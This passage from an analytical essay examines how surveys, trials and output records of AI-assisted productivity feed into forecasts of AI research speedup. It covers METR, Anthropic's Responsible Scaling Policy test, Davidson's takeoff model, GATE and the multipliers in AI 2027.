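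Publicity about METR's trial could reduce the bias. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey, and METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the trial made their estimates more accurate. If the trial has had the same effect on other people's estimates since July 2025, the true increase is larger than the reported one.

METR could check only a few answers against actual work. Seven respondents reported gains of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

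Small changes in wording also affect the answers. METR asked the same people about value in three ways at the same time, including how long they would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, so the highest median gain (100%) was two and a half times the lowest (40%).

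METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. It would also like a third party to run the surveys at several companies. Asking the same people a standard question every few months would help forecasters most, and METR hopes to do this with its own respondents.

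### More code than finished work

Output records, unlike surveys, don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code, which the company sees as rough support for the 50% gain reported in its August 2025 survey. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported a larger increase, with pull requests among 802 developers rising to 2.09 times baseline.

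Smaller or less valuable changes could account for part of each increase. Anthropic's figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in that period.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases, a later stage of the process, by only 30%. A forecaster who estimated uplift from coding activity would get 2.8x, compared with 1.3x from releases. Uplift minus one would then be 1.8 instead of 0.3, six times as large.

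Suppose, for example, that a team writes 10 code changes a week and its reviewers have time for 13. If AI lets the programmers write 28 changes a week, the reviewers can still handle only 13. Coding activity rises by 180%, but finished work rises by 30%. The other 15 changes wait in a queue, or the team drops them. Testing, product decisions and coordination with other teams can limit output in the same way.

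Unlike the team in the example, which keeps writing code it can't use, real teams put some of their extra capacity into work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's employees mentioned documentation, dashboards and small tools, and 8.6% of the company's Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people said they would normally put off. This work can be useful without producing another release. Some of the added activity is also extra work created by using AI. Some employees reported spending more time on Claude-assisted tasks, often because they had to debug or clean up Claude's code.

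The gap may narrow. One commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that a company whose coding has sped up will move people and money to whatever now holds it back. In the commenter's example, programmers could spend part of the week reviewing. How far an AI company can do this depends on the bottleneck, since retraining a programmer as a reviewer is easier than obtaining another cluster of chips.

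### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

For a forecast of AI progress, the most relevant output is better AI. Anthropic watches for a doubling in its own pace of progress because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have at each level of AI capability. One threshold in the policy is AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. The doubling has to come from AI rather than from hiring more people or buying more chips.

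To measure how quickly its models are improving, Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. This suggests that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, or faster, although the lines were fitted to few models and the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score was large.

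Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI hadn't doubled its pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic regards these interviews as its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but either they were smaller than they had first seemed or the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

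Anthropic also argues that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview's release would reflect the abilities of the earlier models that helped build it, not its own. Redwood Research thinks this gets the implication backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

The main disagreement is over how to convert the survey figure into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that a 4x productivity uplift gives an overall multiplier below 2x, and that reaching 2x would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, about 40x. Redwood Research puts the requirement at 5.3x if "uplift" means labor uplift, and believes the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8x. In Redwood Research's formula, overall progress doubles when software progress reaches 2.5x. If that took a 40x labor uplift, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25.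 Redwood Research estimates 0.55, with a plausible range that starts at 0.3. Anthropic must either consider computing power a much tighter constraint than Redwood Research does or think its survey measured something weaker than labor uplift.

In September 2026, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. That finding still allows a wide range of starting values for a forecast. Under Redwood Research's formula, a labor uplift of 1.55x makes overall progress about 1.2x as fast, and an uplift of 4x makes it about 1.75x as fast. Both results are below 2x, so the 4x poll could be right about labor uplift without contradicting Anthropic's finding.

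Forecasters have used the surveys more than the output records. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) cites METR's 2025 trial and a median coding uplift of 2x reported by Anthropic's technical staff, and adds that limited computing power keeps the uplift for AI software R&D much lower. In its August 2026 forecast, the group used the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview surveys to help estimate how fast uplift is growing. Neither post uses Anthropic's pull requests or He and colleagues' data, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results came out after both.

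The choice of evidence can change a forecast by years. When Redwood Research responded to the Mythos Preview poll, its tentative median forecast was that an Automated Coder would arrive in four years. It would shorten that to about 1.3 years if it came to believe that the true labor uplift was 4x.

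## Takeoff models built on the share of tasks automated: Davidson's model and GATE

Some forecasters estimate what share of research tasks AI can perform and calculate the speedup from that, rather than from a measured productivity uplift. The approach comes from economists' models of automation, and it has a natural endpoint, because AI does all the work when the share reaches 100%. Its weakness is that trials and surveys don't measure this share.

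Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model of this kind for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could take AI past 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

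### How Davidson's model works

Each short time step of the simulation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. A curve then gives the share of tasks that AI can perform at that level. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can do all tasks would take $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations to train, and AI that can do 20% of them would take $10^{32}$, a factor of 10,000 fewer.

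AI takes over the tasks it can perform if there are enough chips to replace the people doing them. This speeds up software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. Better software and chips, along with more money for training, raise effective compute for the next step, so AI takes over more tasks.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of the model, gives a simple equation for research input. The simulation also reserves a fixed share of software research for computational experiments, which neither people nor AI workers can replace. Adding that share in the way Davidson adds physical equipment to chip research gives

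$$I = X^{\alpha}\left(L^{1-f}\,C^{f}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $I$ is the total input to software research in a year, $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $C$ is the effective compute used to run AI workers on research. $X$ is the physical computing power available for experiments, $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that can be done only through experiments, and $f$ is the share of the remaining, cognitive tasks that AI has automated. If $\alpha$ is zero, $I$ equals $L$ when AI has automated none of the tasks and $C$ when it has automated all of them, up to a constant that puts them in the same units.

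As automation raises $f$, research depends more on $C$, which grows much faster than the human workforce. Better software also raises $C$, because the same chips can run more AI workers.

The equation overstates the effect of partial automation. Even at $f = 0.2$, when people still do 80% of the cognitive tasks, adding enough AI workers could raise research input without limit. Davidson's simulation therefore uses production functions in which a shortage of work on one task limits total output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an online guide to the mathematics, lists three such functions, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research.

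Assuming a gap of four orders of magnitude, Davidson first estimated that rising human investment alone would take AI from automating 20% of tasks to 100% in about eight years. A more careful simulation, still without help from AI, gave about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy cut this to about five. In 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, the median was 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and chip research.

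The size of the gap matters a great deal, and Davidson estimated it from a comparison of two AI models and from studies of brain size and IQ, not from workplace data. GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might get AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. In the brain comparison, if a 10% larger brain adds 4.5 IQ points, a tenfold larger one adds about 110, which might be enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute, so this comparison suggests only two orders of magnitude. Davidson settled on four but considered anything from one to eight plausible.

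### The speedup at 20% automation

Suppose 100 people divide their time equally among ten research tasks, so each task gets the work of ten people. AI then automates two of the tasks, and the 100 people move to the other eight, which now get 12.5 people each. If AI produces as much on each of its two tasks as 12.5 people would, output on every task rises to 1.25 times what it was, and total research output rises by the same factor.

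AI could produce far more than that on the automated tasks, but the extra output is worth less and less while the other eight tasks hold research back. The speedup is

$$S = \left[(1-f)^{1-\rho} + f\,a^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $a$ is AI's output on each automated task, relative to what people produced on it before, and $\rho$ determines how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$ was −0.5, which he based on evidence he considered only weakly relevant. With $f = 0.2$, the formula gives:

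| AI output on each automated task | Speedup of research |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old level | 1.25x |
| 10 times | 1.65x |
| 100 times | 1.85x |
| unlimited | 1.95x |

The first and last rows are Davidson's minimum and maximum. His minimum is $1/(1-f)$, and his maximum, at $\rho = -0.5$, is the cube of that. Both are uplifts to AI R&D labor, because they leave out any limit from experiments. The maximum agrees with the formula Kwa uses for coding uplift. If coding takes up 20% of researchers' time and becomes instantaneous, Kwa's formula gives 1.95x when the elasticity of substitution is two thirds, which is equivalent to $\rho = -0.5$.

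### What Davidson assumed about AI in 2023

Davidson estimated that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He inferred this from the size of the AI market, not from a productivity study. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating 1% of their work would be worth about $500 billion. Estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, or 0.02% to 0.2% of earnings. Davidson didn't know how reliable these estimates were, and he noted that AI's contribution to the economy could exceed its revenue.

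Revenue across the whole economy is weak evidence about AI research, where people may adopt tools much earlier. Davidson allowed for this by assuming research was somewhat easier to automate. By the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy, for example, it might already have automated 40% of those in research. In his simulations, he rejected parameter combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of software and chip research. He stated the 5% limit without citing a measurement of how fast researchers worked with AI.

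In the speedup formula, 5% automation gives a labor uplift of 1.05x to 1.17x. The trial evidence available at the time could have supported a higher figure. Peng and colleagues had already reported that Copilot made freelancers 2.26x as fast at writing a small server. If that had applied to all coding, and coding was half of research work, the labor uplift would have been about 1.39x. That uplift corresponds to an automated share of 10% to 28%, which Davidson would have rejected. His lower figure was probably nearer the truth, because one small server is a poor basis for extrapolating to all of AI research. Still, using the trial instead of market data could have raised the assumed share of research automated severalfold.

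The 1% and 5% limits affect the forecast indirectly. Davidson's model calculates today's share of automation from the largest training run so far and the compute that each level of automation requires, instead of taking that share as a starting value. The limits are therefore a check on those compute requirements.

Suppose full automation takes $10^{30}$ operations and the gap between 20% and 100% automation is four orders of magnitude. AI would then reach 20% at $10^{26}$ operations. Davidson's curve makes the gap between 1% and 20% half as wide, so AI would reach 1% at $10^{24}$. The largest training run had already used about $3 \times 10^{24}$, so AI should have been automating more than 1% of the economy, and Davidson would have rejected this combination. The widest gap between 20% and 100% that passes the 1% check is about 3.7 orders of magnitude. If he had believed that AI could already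 automate 20% of tasks, a gap of up to 5.5 would have passed. Across all his simulations, the checks lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

Evidence that AI already does more of the work would therefore lengthen the forecast period between 20% and 100% automation, if the requirement for full automation stays the same. It would also bring the forecast date of full automation forward, because AI would have started helping with research earlier.

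Small errors in estimating $f$, the share of tasks now automated, have little direct effect on the predicted speed of research. Davidson expected human input to software research to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognized AI's potential, and effective compute to grow by about 100% a year. In the simple equation, AI adds $f$ times the growth of effective compute to the growth of research input, which is one percentage point a year at 1% automation and five at 5%. AI's contribution matches that of human investment only when $f$ reaches about 25%, or perhaps 35% once bottlenecks are included.

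When Davidson varied the parameters one at a time, the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap mattered most. Productivity studies provide little evidence about either. They could help estimate two other parameters he lists as important: how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy, and how much the remaining human tasks hold research back. A forecaster could estimate the first by comparing uplift at AI companies with uplift at other firms, if someone measured both the same way.

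Davidson doesn't appear to have revised his estimate of the share of tasks currently automated since METR's 2025 trial. Coefficient Giving's page still has the 2023 figures, with a note that some of the content may be outdated. The online description gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date for full automation of 2045 instead of 2043.

### Converting a measured speedup into a share

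The speedup formula also works in reverse. A forecaster who has an estimate of labor uplift can calculate what share of tasks AI would have to automate to produce it:

| AI R&D labor uplift | Share if AI output is unlimited | Share if AI only keeps pace with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3% | 9% |
| 1.25x | 7% | 20% |
| 1.55x | 14% | 35% |
| 2x | 21% | 50% |
| 4x | 37% | 75% |

Even a precise measurement of uplift leaves the share of tasks automated uncertain by a factor of two or three. METR's simpler timelines model avoids this ambiguity by using only the right-hand column.

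The table suggests that AI research may already have reached Davidson's 20% mark. Redwood Research's guess for April 2026, a labor uplift of 1.55x, corresponds to between 14% and 35% of tasks. Davidson's personal median for going from 20% to 100% of software and chip research was five years, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take one year or less and a 20% chance that it would take more than 12. The difference between reaching 20% in 2025 and reaching it in 2027 matters little compared with that range.

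The conversion assumes that AI saves time by taking over whole tasks. Davidson defined tasks as the smallest steps of a job, so that AI either does a step or doesn't. Under this definition, an assistant that writes a function for a programmer to correct has automated the typing but not the checking. But for the developers in METR's 2025 trial, checking and cleaning up AI output was extra work created by using AI, which the share of tasks automated doesn't account for.

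Davidson's model also cannot account for a slowdown. The speed factor of 0.84x from METR's trial would imply that AI had automated a negative share of tasks. In the model, AI takes over a task only when that is worthwhile, whereas the developers in METR's trial kept using tools that slowed them down. The model also includes no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it. Davidson expected such delays to be short in AI research because it has fewer regulations and no customers to persuade.

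A trial can also underestimate the share, because "readily automate" describes what organizations could do within a year of trying. Developers who are learning a tool, or whose projects lack the documentation an AI agent needs, might not benefit from it in a trial even if AI could take over a fifth of their work after a year of reorganization. METR's slowdown is therefore compatible with a substantial share in Davidson's sense, but is not evidence for one.

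*Takeoff speeds report* includes several objections to measuring progress by the share of tasks automated. One is that people invent new tasks, so AI that could do everything people were paid for in 2020 might be unable to do the work they had moved on to by 2030. Davidson replies that the model partly covers this, because tasks that AI can't do become more important as it automates the others, but he accepts that the objection still has some force.

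Another objection is that nobody can measure the share in practice. Davidson agrees that precise claims would be very hard to evaluate. In principle, a researcher could list the tasks people do, weight them by pay and ask whether AI could do each one, but this would involve many arbitrary judgments. He suggests that a skeptic treat the share as an arbitrary scale of capability between today's AI and AI that can do everything. That is reasonable for a simulation, but forecasters then lose the share's main advantage, which is that someone could check it against evidence. Speedups are hard to measure too, as METR's follow-up showed, but an experiment can at least produce an estimate. AI 2027 assigns a speedup directly to each of its milestones.

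### GATE

Davidson acknowledged that he hadn't modeled why companies and governments would invest in AI. He assumed instead that spending would jump to a faster growth rate when the world "woke up" to AI's potential, which he set at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model.

Epoch AI's GATE is an integrated assessment model that links the economy to AI development in a single simulation, much as such models in climate economics link the economy to the climate. In GATE, computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which automates more tasks. Automation raises economic output, and the prospect of further gains affects how much people invest in AI. The model also includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding investment quickly. None of these components is a measurement of how much AI helps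 developers.

If investment drives software research, a forecaster needs to know how investors will respond to automation as well as how much automation will raise output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and spends one of them on AI software research. If automation raises output to 125 and the research share stays at 1%, research spending rises to 1.25 units. If investors also double the research share because they expect larger profits, spending rises to 2.5 units, and most of the increase comes from their decision rather than from automation.

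A coding trial measures how much more a given group of developers can do, not how much more money investors will provide. More productive research gives investors a reason to spend more, but a forecaster can't calculate how much more from the trial's results. Revenue, planned spending and the returns investors expect are more relevant to a model driven by investment. Such a model is also less suited to the possibility that AI speeds up research inside a few companies well before it affects the wider economy. In Davidson's model, by contrast, AI workers contribute directly to software research, so research can speed up before output grows much.

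Epoch AI published GATE in March 2025, four months before METR published its trial. Users can set their own parameters and policies in an interactive version of the model, so someone who thinks the trial justifies a slower start can see how that changes the results. Because the results depend on the user's settings, they are better read as scenarios than as a single forecast.

### Starting from full automation

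In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden ask how much software could improve after a company deploys AI that can do all the work of AI research. They call such AI ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". Present-day productivity matters much less here, because the answer depends on how many AI systems a company could run as researchers and how good they would be.

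Davidson's 2023 report illustrates this with an example in which 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed progress would be 100 times harder by the time of full automation, so a doubling would then take 4 million researcher-years. A company that had trained its AI on $10^{32}$ operations over four months could use a tenth of those chips to run about 100 million AI researchers. They would need about two weeks for a doubling, although Davidson cautiously said a month. He didn't want readers to trust the exact numbers, and he warned that a shortage of computing power for experiments could become a serious constraint at that speed. None of the numbers is an estimate of how much AI helps researchers today.

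The August 2025 model has four main parameters: the initial speedup of software progress when a company deploys ASARA; the return to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort; the distance to the limits of software efficiency; and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden based the distance to the limits largely on interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and they consider this estimate especially speculative. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

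The initial speedup is the parameter closest to a productivity figure, but forecasters can't take it from today's studies. Someone using a coding assistant still decides what to try and interprets the results, whereas ASARA would do both. One forecaster could put today's labor uplift at 1.2x and another at 2x, and they could still agree about the effect of replacing every researcher with thousands of fast copies of an AI model.

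Today's uplift matters more if the initial boost is gradual. AI will probably have sped up research considerably before it can do all of it, so a realistic simulation should include the rise in speed between now and full automation. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation makes software progress ten times as fast, that reaching it requires as much further progress as people would make unaided in two years, and that the speed rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. Full automation is then about 8.3 months away if software progress is 1.2x as fast today, and about 6 months away if it is already 2x as fast.

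The disagreement about current speed changes the date of full automation by a little over two months. If full automation required four years of unaided progress, both forecast times would double, and the first forecaster's would be more than 16 months. The amount of progress remaining therefore matters more than the current speed, and a productivity study doesn't measure it.

Davidson and Houlden start at or near full automation, so they also leave open when it will happen. Their results apply whether AI reaches that level in 2028 or 2045, as long as the four parameters are similar when it does. The paper came out a month after METR's trial, but the slowdown found in the trial gave them little reason to change it, because none of the four parameters describes how productive researchers are with today's tools. The return to research has a larger effect on whether progress keeps accelerating,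 and economists have since estimated it with growth models fitted to data up to 2026.

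## AI 2027: a starting value from judgment and a small survey

AI 2027 directly estimates how much faster AI makes software progress, at present and at each future milestone, and uses a formula to fill in the values between. Davidson's model instead derives research speed from the share of tasks that AI has automated. Productivity studies could have informed only AI 2027's estimate for the present, but AI 2027 bases that estimate on judgment, checked against answers from a handful of researchers. The estimate affects the forecast much less than the formula does.

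### What the multiplier counts

Kokotajlo and Lifland call AI software R&D uplift the "AI R&D progress multiplier". It measures how much faster the leading AI company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Only models from after 2024 count as AI help, so the baseline includes any gains researchers already had from the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024.

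The company without AI help still works with the AI models it develops. It can run experiments on them, train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or compress a large model into a smaller one. Kokotajlo and Lifland call these uses "static" and don't count them toward the multiplier. The company can't have AI improve the training process or suggest, prioritize, or code experiments. The multiplier therefore covers only help with the kind of work that human researchers do.

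Neither version of the company is allowed to add much computing power, perhaps 1% at most. Kokotajlo and Lifland also hold the human workforce at the size they project for OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in the scenario, ignoring any effect of AI on hiring. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people. If AI took over the work of half the researchers and the company let them go, the version without AI would have half as many people and make slower progress, so the multiplier would rise even though AI was no more useful than before.

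The multiplier accounts for limited computing power but not for research getting harder over time, which the forecasts include separately. Nobody can measure the multiplier directly, because that would require two identical AI companies.

### The scenario's figures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which, in early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. OpenBrain's executives start to take security more seriously because China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the weights of their latest model.

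The website version of *AI 2027* has a dashboard of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls. Together with the figure for early 2026, its multipliers give this path:

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05x |
| April 2025 | 1.13x |
| August 2025 | 1.21x |
| December 2025 | 1.30x |
| Early 2026 | 1.5x |
| End of 2026 | 1.9x |

Uplift minus one rises 18-fold in two years, from 0.05 to 0.9. It then more than quadruples to 4 in three months, because OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 5x. They assign 25x to an AI as good as the best human AI researcher but much faster, 250x to a vastly better AI researcher and 2,000x to artificial superintelligence, based mostly on judgment and informal surveys.

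Under Redwood Research's formula, the 1.9x multiplier on software progress for the end of 2026 would require a labor uplift of about 3.2x. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes for 2024, that multiplier makes overall progress 1.45x as fast.

### Where the present-day estimate came from

AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive is in a separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). *Timelines Forecast* gives Nikola Jurkovic's "current guess" that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster than it would have been without them. Eli Lifland roughly agrees. They cite no study and show no calculation for this range. The simulation draws uplift minus one from a lognormal distribution whose median is the geometric mean of 0.03 and 0.30, the two ends of the range. That median is about 0.095, so the typical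 simulation starts with an uplift of about 1.1x.

For the near future, Lifland and Jurkovic similarly guess that algorithmic progress will be 5–60% faster than in 2024 when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They define saturation as an average score roughly equal to what the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. They expect such AI to be about twice as useful as the tools of 2024. As an example, they suggest that a 50% increase in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%, because computing power is limited. In Redwood Research's formula, this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.34 on labor, compared with Redwood's own 0.55.

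A questionnaire for AI 2027 also went to people who work on AI at leading companies. It included an optional question about how much AI assistance was currently multiplying algorithmic progress. Lifland later listed five answers he had received between November 2024 and March 2025, mostly in November. One person, who no longer worked at a leading company, answered 1.05x to 1.1x, and the others answered 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The median is 1.2x. The mean is about 1.35x, or 1.18x without the highest answer.

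Lifland thought these answers were probably too high. He expected researchers to underestimate how much less their company's progress speeds up than their own labor does, especially in a written survey with no chance to discuss the question. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents hadn't understood the difference. If the median respondent was describing the speedup in their own labor, Redwood Research's formula converts the 1.2x to a 1.11x speedup in software progress.

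The dashboard's figure for December 2024 is lower still, at 1.05x. This correction alone would need an exponent of about 0.27 to reduce 1.2x to 1.05x, just below the range that Redwood Research considers plausible. But Lifland had other reasons for the lower figure. Survey respondents estimated the speedup relative to having no models from after 2022, while the dashboard used a baseline of no models from after 2023, which makes AI's contribution look smaller. The authors also gave weight to their own views because they had thought about the question for longer than the respondents. Lifland couldn't recall exactly how they arrived at 1.05x, but guessed that they had estimated it mostly independently of the survey and then checked it against the results. He described the early figures as rough best guesses that hadn't taken much of their time.

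Some readers thought the figures were too low. One argued that the multiplier in April 2025 was closer to 2x than to 1.13x, citing conversations with a physicist turned AI researcher and the heads of two large engineering teams. Another commenter pointed to an online discussion from March 2025 in which most people had reported much smaller gains or doubted the large ones. Lifland agreed that a repeat of the survey might well produce a median of 1.33x or more, but he would still have discounted it. The survey had only five answers, at least two of which may have been to a different question, so it is weak evidence on whether the right figure was 1.05x or 1.3x.

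Neither *Timelines Forecast* nor *Takeoff Forecast* cites a trial of how much AI helps developers. Both use METR's measurements of what AI can do by itself. METR's developer trial came out three months after AI 2027. Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial and Google's trial were already available, but a rough conversion suggests that they wouldn't have changed the estimate. If coding is half of research work, more code can't substitute for the other half, and Redwood Research's exponent is right, Google's coding uplift of 1.27x makes software progress 1.06x as fast, and Peng and colleagues' 2.26x makes it 1.20x as fast. Both results fall within Jurkovic's range of 3–30%. METR's 0.84x would have given 0.95x, outside that range.

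### How guesses about components became 5x

The 5x for a superhuman coder is an estimate of how much near-instant coding would speed up research that still depends on experiments and human judgment. By definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this as coding about 100 times as fast. They then guess how much each of several changes would speed up research:

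| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2x to 2x |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Relying on identical AI coders with the same blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

The largest component comes from how companies share chips among teams. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a team that normally has 20% of the chips would go only about 1.5x as fast if the company gave it all of them today, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could start its next experiment soon after the last one finished, and might go about 5x as fast with all the chips. The company could then concentrate on its most urgent project instead of running many side by side.

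AI coders would also get more research out of the same computing power. They could check every experiment for bugs before it started, watch it as it ran, and stop it once the result was clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching.

Multiplying the components gives 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x. The interval is narrow because overestimates of some components offset underestimates of others in the calculation. If all the guesses erred in the same direction, the product could be as low as 1.9x or as high as 18x. Such errors are quite possible, since several of the guesses depend on how well extra coding can make up for a shortage of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the interval understates their uncertainty.

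AI 2027 settled on 5x after considering what the breakdown left out. Superhuman coders might also help choose experiments or build better training environments, which would raise the figure, while unknown bottlenecks would lower it. The method was also suspect because it produced 417x when extended to an AI that could replace the best human researchers. AI 2027 considered that far too high and used survey-based estimates instead to arrive at 25x.

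An earlier survey of five current and former AI company employees showed the same tendency. The respondents imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they estimated that AI progress would be about 5x as fast, on a geometric average. But their estimates for the separate ways this would help multiplied to about 14x. If the breakdown for the superhuman coder were too high by the same ratio, the result would be about 2x instead of 5.8x. The direct answers may instead have been too low, since people find it hard to imagine several improvements at once. We can't tell which explanation is right from five people's opinions about a hypothetical company.

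For a superhuman coder's effect in the timelines simulation, Jurkovic used a median of 5.5x with an 80% interval from 2x to 20x, while Lifland used 8.5x with an interval from 2.5x to 40x. They therefore disagreed more about this effect than about the effect of the AI tools in use at the time.

### Filling in the years between

A forecast also needs a multiplier for every day between the present and the superhuman coder. The simulation first estimates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separate the two. It then advances one day at a time. Each day, it calculates the multiplier from the fraction of that progress already made, works out how much progress the day adds, and repeats. The published code uses the formula

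$$m(x) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

where $m_0$ is the multiplier at the start, $m_1$ is the multiplier for a superhuman coder, and $x$ is the fraction of the progress already made. The multiplier grows by the same percentage for each unit of progress. Since research speeds up along the way, the halfway point in progress comes after the halfway point in time.

Suppose the multiplier is 1.1x at the start and 5x at the end. Halfway through, it is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{1.1 \times 5}$, or 2.35x. If AI gave no speedup at the start ($m_0$ = 1.0x), the halfway value would be $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24x, so removing today's speedup entirely hardly changes the forecast.

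Another way to interpolate between the start and end values is to let uplift minus one grow by a constant percentage. The AI Futures Project now prefers this method when it extrapolates uplift. With a start of 1.1x, uplift minus one rises from 0.1 to 4. Halfway through, it is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 4}$, or 0.63, so the multiplier is 1.63x. The start and end values are the same as before, but the speedup above normal at the halfway point is less than half as large.

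| Multiplier at the start | Halfway value, interpolating uplift | Halfway value, interpolating uplift minus one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | 2.24x | undefined |
| 1.05x | 2.29x | 1.45x |
| 1.1x | 2.35x | 1.63x |
| 1.2x | 2.45x | 1.89x |
| 1.3x | 2.55x | 2.10x |

The choice of rule therefore mattered far more than the starting value, and it also determined how much the starting value could matter. Going from 1.05x to 1.3x is a 24% rise under the published rule, but the other rule interpolates uplift minus one, which becomes six times as large. A forecaster using that rule needs a good estimate of today's uplift and can't start from no speedup, because doubling zero gives zero.

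The effect on dates is smaller than the effect on the halfway multiplier, because only software progress speeds up. The original code averages the software multiplier with the growth of computing power, which it holds at the 2024 rate for the first few years. Suppose a superhuman coder is 48 months of progress away at the 2024 pace. Under the published rule, with a start of 1.1x and an end of 5x, it arrives in about 29 months. Starting at 1.0x delays it by one month, and interpolating uplift minus one delays it by five months.

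*Takeoff Forecast* uses the same rule for the period after the superhuman coder, where the choice of rule makes almost no difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that people working without AI help would usually need four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers. If the multiplier rises from 5x to 25x over that period, the work takes 4.8 months under the published rule and 4.9 months if the multiplier minus one grows at a constant rate. The two rules diverge only when the multiplier is close to one, as it was in 2025. The takeoff forecast also starts once the superhuman coder exists, so it doesn't use today's multiplier.

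In May 2025, Lifland changed how the timelines simulation turned research effort into progress. The original version didn't properly account for diminishing returns. In the new one, each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, and the multiplier applies to the effort. This delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by 13 months in the version that extrapolates time horizons and by 8 months in the version that starts from RE-Bench.

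### titotal's critique of the speedups

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the timelines model. Much of it concerns the shape of the time horizon curve, but titotal also tested the speedup formula by running it backward, using negative values of $x$ to calculate the multiplier for years before the simulation starts. For 2022, titotal got a multiplier of around 0.6x.

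A multiplier of 0.6x makes no sense under AI 2027's own definition, in which a company that doesn't use AI has a multiplier of 1x. It would mean that AI had been holding research back. It also conflicts with Jurkovic's estimate that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress 3–30% faster. AI 2027 used that estimate as the simulation's starting value, but the formula made it only one point on a curve that was already rising steeply.

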